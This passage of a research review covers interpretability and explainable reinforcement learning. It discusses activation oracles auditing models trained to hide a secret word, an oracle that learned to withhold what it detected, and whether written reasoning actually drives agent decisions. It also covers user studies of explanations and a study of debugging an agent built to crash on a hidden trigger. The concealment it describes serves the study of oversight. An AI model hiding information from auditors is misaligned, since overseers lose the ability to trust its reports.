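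Two other measures worked much better. One was the share of answers that agreed when the same question was asked 20 times. The other came from giving the oracles a list of 20 possible words and comparing the probabilities they assigned to them. Using the list also raised accuracy from 22–43 per cent to 53–65 per cent, and the more confident half of the answers was right at least nine times in ten. In free text, the oracles had often written a general word such as "secret" or "password" even when their probabilities favoured the right word among the 20. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

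Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides. The effect was clearest for target models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without naming it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it. The differences were smaller for target models that refused to discuss the secret, which were harder for every oracle. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the target model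 doesn't contain it.

### Reasoning that comes before the action

Unlike an oracle's answer, which comes after the target model has acted, a language-model agent's written reasoning can affect what the agent does, because the model reads its own text before it acts. If the agent writes "there is dirt on the left, so I'll turn left", the sentence may be a step in the decision, or it may rationalise a choice the model had already made. In the second case, an overseer who approves the reasoning has approved something that didn't determine the action.

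Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning determines its action by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues did a version of this when they switched a model's choice by adding a sentence in favour of another action. Their result shows that written reasoning can determine an action, but not that the model's own, unedited reasoning usually does.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested whether a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning, using an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can act with or without written reasoning, and also trained versions of it by reinforcement learning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but this is not clear evidence that they depended on it, because replacing the missing text with neutral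 filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards how it acts without reasoning, speaking at almost every opportunity.

The fairer comparison is between filler and the first half of the real reasoning. Keeping the first half moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning, so the content mattered. The effect was modest but statistically reliable for the original model. The versions trained by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, though its size varied across training runs.

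Probes gave similar results. Before the original model began to reason, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read only the conversation did almost as well, at 0.63. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.98. This is consistent with the decision forming while the model writes, although by then the probe may also be picking up what the text says.

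Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to rely on its reasoning more. They gave a reward of

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if finishing the reasoning led to a different decision from cutting it short. This did not measurably increase the model's reliance on the content. A model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it says. The reasons it stated did match the researchers' labels more often, in 47 per cent of cases compared with 38 per cent before training, but a reason can be correct about the conversation without being the model's reason for speaking.

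A version trained to answer at once made the best decisions in the study. It scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 for the original model with reasoning. This version gave no reasoning for an overseer to inspect, and a probe could read its decision before it had written anything.

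## Whether people can act on an explanation

An overseer reads an agent's reasoning to make a decision, such as whether to let the agent continue. An explanation can be true and still not help with any decision, so researchers also ask whether it is actionable. Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation actionable if it can change what people do. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Those decisions must also serve a purpose outside interpretability research, such as making the model safer. They grade research on concreteness (how precisely it specifies the action) and validation (how good the evidence is that the action helps). A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

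A persuasive false explanation can meet the first definition. Suppose the cleaning robot turns left because the left-hand wall is brown, but a caretaker has been told that it wants the dirt. The caretaker mops the left passage to keep the robot out, and the robot turns left anyway. The explanation was actionable in Gyevnar and Towers's sense because it changed the caretaker's behaviour, but their tests, which compare people's predictions with what the agent does, would expose the error. On Orgad and colleagues' scales, the mopping is a concrete action that fails validation.

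Both definitions allow a false explanation that happens to work. If every passage with a brown wall is also dirty, a caretaker who believes the explanation about dirt will correctly predict every turn. Similarly, in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, highlighting punctuation improves users' decisions without giving them any true information about the model's reasoning.

A complete list of the network's weights is true, but the caretaker can't do anything with it, so it fails both definitions. An engineer could give the list to a program that searches for the inputs that change the turn, and then act on the results. So whether an explanation is actionable, unlike whether it is true, depends on the reader and the reader's tools. Orgad and colleagues likewise treat understandability as independent of faithfulness, and ask researchers to name the people who are supposed to act.

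### The case for judging explanations by their use

Orgad and colleagues argue that actionability should be a core standard for interpretability research. People usually justify this research by its benefits, such as safer or more reliable models, but a paper can be published for a new method alone. Researchers then compare the method with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer found the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8 per cent of submissions. Orgad and colleagues add that acting on a finding also tests whether it is true, because a finding that is only an artefact of the analysis should fail when someone builds on it.

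One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which findings will be useful. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven research for this reason. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want a yardstick for the field and don't require every paper to lead to immediate action. But one of their own examples supports Bau. In 2021, researchers proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that stores values under keys. The proposal recommended no specific action, so a reviewer who judged it by actionability at the time would have undervalued it, but later methods for editing a model's knowledge built on it.

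Others object that safety should be the only goal, and that insights which make models more capable may do harm. Orgad and colleagues include both safety and capability as goals. The two sides disagree about what people should do with explanations, so measuring how actionable an explanation is cannot settle the question.

Practitioners object that simpler methods often work better. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. Orgad and colleagues accept that many lines of interpretability research still lack evidence of an advantage over simpler methods, and want researchers to include those methods as baselines.

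Successful action is evidence that an explanation is true only if rival explanations would probably have led to failure. If all the brown-walled passages in a building are dirty, predicting an agent's turns there can't show whether it responds to the wall or the dirt. Cleaning one of those passages can, because only the explanation that cites the dirt then predicts a right turn.

### What each task rewards

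Researchers can ask people how well they understood an explanation, or give them a task that they can get right or wrong. Gyevnar and Towers call the first measure subjective and the second objective. They accept that subjective measures are useful for learning what people prefer, but warn that the answers depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Many papers use neither measure. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning.

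Gyevnar and Towers describe several objective tasks, each of which favours some kinds of explanation:

| Task | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Knowing how the agent responds in a given state | The purpose of a long series of actions |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Knowing what the agent is working towards | The reasons for a particular move |
| Predict the next sub-goal | Knowing the next stage of the agent's plan | Anything outside the stages that researchers have labelled |
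| Find a change that alters the action | Knowing what the action depends on | How the action serves the goal |
| Complete a task with the agent | Coordinating well with it | Whether the team needed the explanation at all |

Predicting the next action is the easiest task to set up, but people can often guess the answer. At a junction where the left passage is always dirty, someone who believes that the robot always turns left will get a perfect score. Some tasks also rule out the explanations that would help most, because they give away the answer. This applies to naming the next action in the first task and showing a counterfactual state in the fourth. Identifying a goal requires several agents trained with different rewards. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand.

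For teams, Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as two agents blocking each other's way. Researchers can record how long people take on any task, but the times are noisy.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues ran the second task with 100 people recruited online. They trained four deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The first earned a reward for each dot it ate, and the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. The third gained 0.5 for every step it survived. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step it survived, so it learned to lose lives quickly.

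Each participant saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent had done from a similar state in training. The second described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart. The third stated the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map. The table includes participants' accuracy on the answers they marked "confident" or "very confident", and their average rating of how well they had understood the agent's goal from the explanation:

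| Explanation | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when confident (%) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar state | 53.0 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9 | 37 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7 | 28 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 24 | 3.23 |

One goal inflated the result for expected rewards. Only the agent trying to lose lives expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs. They were right about this agent 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the other three. The minus signs came from how the researchers had written the reward. If they had given the agent +1 for losing a life, the signs would have disappeared, although the goal would have been much the same.

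When participants saw the description of the next action, they also did well on one goal, identifying the agent that tried to survive with 46.5 per cent accuracy. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, more often than any other goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent wants to stay alive.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the three weaker explanations, participants were confident or very confident in 588 answers, and only 29 per cent of those were right. People who were very confident after reading the next action were right 21 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with confidence only when participants watched the videos, though four of the five answers marked "very unconfident" were right.

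Participants' sense of how well they understood an explanation was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They thought they had understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. They rated their understanding of expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with these was the second highest. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent.

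The saliency maps may have misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. To infer a goal from a map, a person has to assume that the network relies on the same parts of the screen that a person with that goal would look at, and this assumption seems to have been false for these agents.

The study compared explanations with guessing but had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the videos added to what people would have worked out from the game state. The videos show behaviour, so their success is evidence that watching an agent helps people infer its goal, not that people learned anything about its network. Towers and colleagues note that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly.

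### Reward bars and saliency maps

Expected rewards may be more useful when people can see what each reward is for. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested this with 124 people who had never majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it made 14 decisions about which of four objects to attack. One group saw bars that split each action's Q-value by type of reward, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

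People who saw both explanations, reward bars and saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Across the groups, reward bars had a significant effect, while saliency maps had only a marginal one (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped a few participants spot the agent's "paranoia", its mistaken prediction of penalties for attacking its own side. Only eight people noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars. The researchers traced the paranoia to the training algorithm, which had learned the value of a policy that sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. The trained agent no longer explored, so the predicted penalties would not come.

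Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's choices. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also needed more time, and ran out of it on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. An explanation can therefore help people describe an agent without helping them predict its choices, so using only one of these tasks in the study would have led to a different conclusion.

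### Choosing what to show

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared the effects of adding saliency maps and choosing better clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people short video summaries of them. The summaries contained either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or randomly chosen moments. Half of the participants saw saliency maps overlaid on the videos.

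When people had to pick the better of two agents, those who saw random moments without maps were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Those who saw important moments without maps were right 70 per cent of the time. Adding maps raised accuracy to 65 per cent for random moments, an improvement that was not quite statistically significant, and to 71 per cent for important moments. Seeing important moments also helped people identify the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy, but seeing maps did not.

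The maps did seem to help people notice that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pac-Man, since people who had seen the maps mentioned this more often in their written descriptions. But fewer than one in three of these participants' justifications mentioned the highlighting. In pilot tests, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent hadn't yet learned what was important.

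Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, shown as charts, in studies of a motorway game (127 people) and Pac-Man (159 people). Participants said which of two types of reward an agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. The charts significantly improved their answers in both games, while showing important moments helped only in Pac-Man. Overall, charts for important moments did no better than charts for ordinary ones.

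Combining charts with important moments may help when an agent's preferences are close. One driver agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw charts judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time for important moments and 44 per cent for ordinary ones. People who saw only videos were correct 26 per cent of the time for important moments and 18 per cent for ordinary ones.

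Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the charts. Participants had to judge which reward an agent valued more, and the charts showed those values. Someone who wanted to know when the agent might crash would probably have learned more from the videos. As in the study by Towers and colleagues, participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well they did. In the motorway environment, all four groups were about equally confident and satisfied, although the groups with charts gave better answers.

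### Letting people ask questions

A fixed summary may leave out the moment a developer needs to see. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that lets people search recordings of an agent. In a motorway game, a user can ask for clips that start with the agent in lane 1 and end with it in lane 4, and can add a condition for what happens in between. The system translates the request into a logical formula and returns the clips that satisfy it. In a first study, they analysed the answers of 38 people who had to match requests with clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent answered correctly.

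The second study was closer to real debugging. Amitai and colleagues built a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. They asked 13 graduate students to find the trigger. Eight could search the recordings, while the other five could only page through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Four of the eight students with the search system identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five without it. The students who could not search started with better guesses. Four of them proposed the right trigger after seeing two example videos, but three later gave it up for a vaguer answer. They could not retrieve the cases that would have tested their idea, and one said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour would not help. A student with the search system could ask for clips in which the car was in lane 2 but not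 above another car, and check whether the agent still drove normally.

This sample is too small for statistical conclusions, and the first author sat with each student and encouraged them to think aloud. But the study suggests why search could help. To find a fault, a developer has to rule out other causes, which requires choosing which cases to look at.

### Showing the world the agent needed

Someone who can't retrain an agent may still be able to change its surroundings. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, designed explanations for this purpose. To the agent's world model, which predicts the next state, they added a second model that works backwards, and trained it on the same recordings in reverse order. To explain why the agent did not take the action a user wanted, the program works as follows:

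1. The first model predicts the state that the wanted action would have led to.
2. The second model takes this predicted state and the wanted action, and generates the state that should have come before.
3. The program shows the generated state to the user next to the real one.

If the cleaning robot turned right and the user wanted it to turn left, the generated picture might show dirt in the left passage. The user could then see that dirt was missing.

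Singh and colleagues tested the method with 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world where the ingredients included lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. The group that saw the generated pictures was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the group that did not. When the object was not essential to the recipe, these figures fell to 27 and 3 per cent. The group with the pictures also reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

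This is a large effect, but the experiment favoured the method. Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. A picture of what the agent needed was therefore likely to resemble the original layout, and participants could look for what had changed. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. The procedure also never runs the policy on the generated state to confirm that the agent would take the wanted action.

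Participants identified the cause of each failure but did not try to correct it. Singh and colleagues only suggest that people could use the pictures to control an agent by rearranging its surroundings. If the agent has learned only one layout, people may have little choice except to restore it.

### Teaching grandmasters

When an agent is better than any person at its task, people may want to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess only by playing against itself. They developed a method to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero and found prototype positions for each one. They showed these to four top grandmasters, who all became better at solving the prototype positions.

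This study is some of the best evidence that people can use information from inside an agent. The participants were already among the strongest chess players in the world, so a method that only restated common chess knowledge would probably not have helped them. However, the sample was only four players, and their better results on prototype positions don't establish that they would win more games.

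The result also doesn't depend on a faithful account of how AlphaZero chooses its moves. Suppose a concept picks out positions in which a surprising sacrifice works. A grandmaster can learn to find the sacrifice even if AlphaZero finds it in some other way, because the move is good either way. A concept used for teaching only has to be accurate about chess, but a developer who wants to change how AlphaZero plays needs one that also describes how the network chooses its moves.

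### Repairing the agent

None of these user studies asked participants to repair an agent. Engineers can test an explanation by making the change it suggests and measuring whether the agent improves. Orgad and colleagues cite work on robots that learn from demonstrations, in which researchers used influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration helped or harmed the robot's performance. Using these estimates to select demonstrations, the researchers matched or exceeded the best earlier results with 33 per cent of the original data.

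Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied a similar test to the rules they extract from trained policies. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a good response to a pole that leans left should also work, in mirror image, when the pole leans right. A trained network may have learned one side better than the other. Their program takes a rule from one part of the state space, mirrors it and lets it override the network in the mirror-image part. If the total reward rises, the program has found a weakness in the network and a way to correct it.

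On a task where a cart balances two linked poles, 38 per cent of attempts improved on the network, and the best raised its reward by 5 per cent. No attempt helped on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. On the other tasks where the rules helped, the best gains were also small, at roughly 3 to 4 per cent. The method tried 50 random transformations for each of several ways of mirroring, so some gains could be luck. Before crediting the rules, we would want to know how often random overrides of the same size help.

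A program did all the mirroring and testing, so these gains are not evidence that a person could read the rules and think of the repair. An engineer who adopted the improved policy would be acting on the results, which fits Orgad and colleagues' definition, but the rules might not have changed anyone's understanding of the agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate how interpretable the rules were and left a human study for later. They say it is not yet known whether people would agree with the ratings.

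A fuller test would give two groups of developers the same faulty agents and allow them the same amount of retraining, but give only one group the explanation. With the half-trained robot, for example, a developer who has its belief map would know to send it left once more. A developer without the map might raise the reward for dirt, which would do nothing if the robot never explored, because it would never go left to collect the new reward. But making the robot explore more would also fix the fault, perhaps with little extra retraining, so the test should credit the explanation only with what it saves over that method. Both groups would also have to test the robot elsewhere, because more exploration could make it fall down the stairs.
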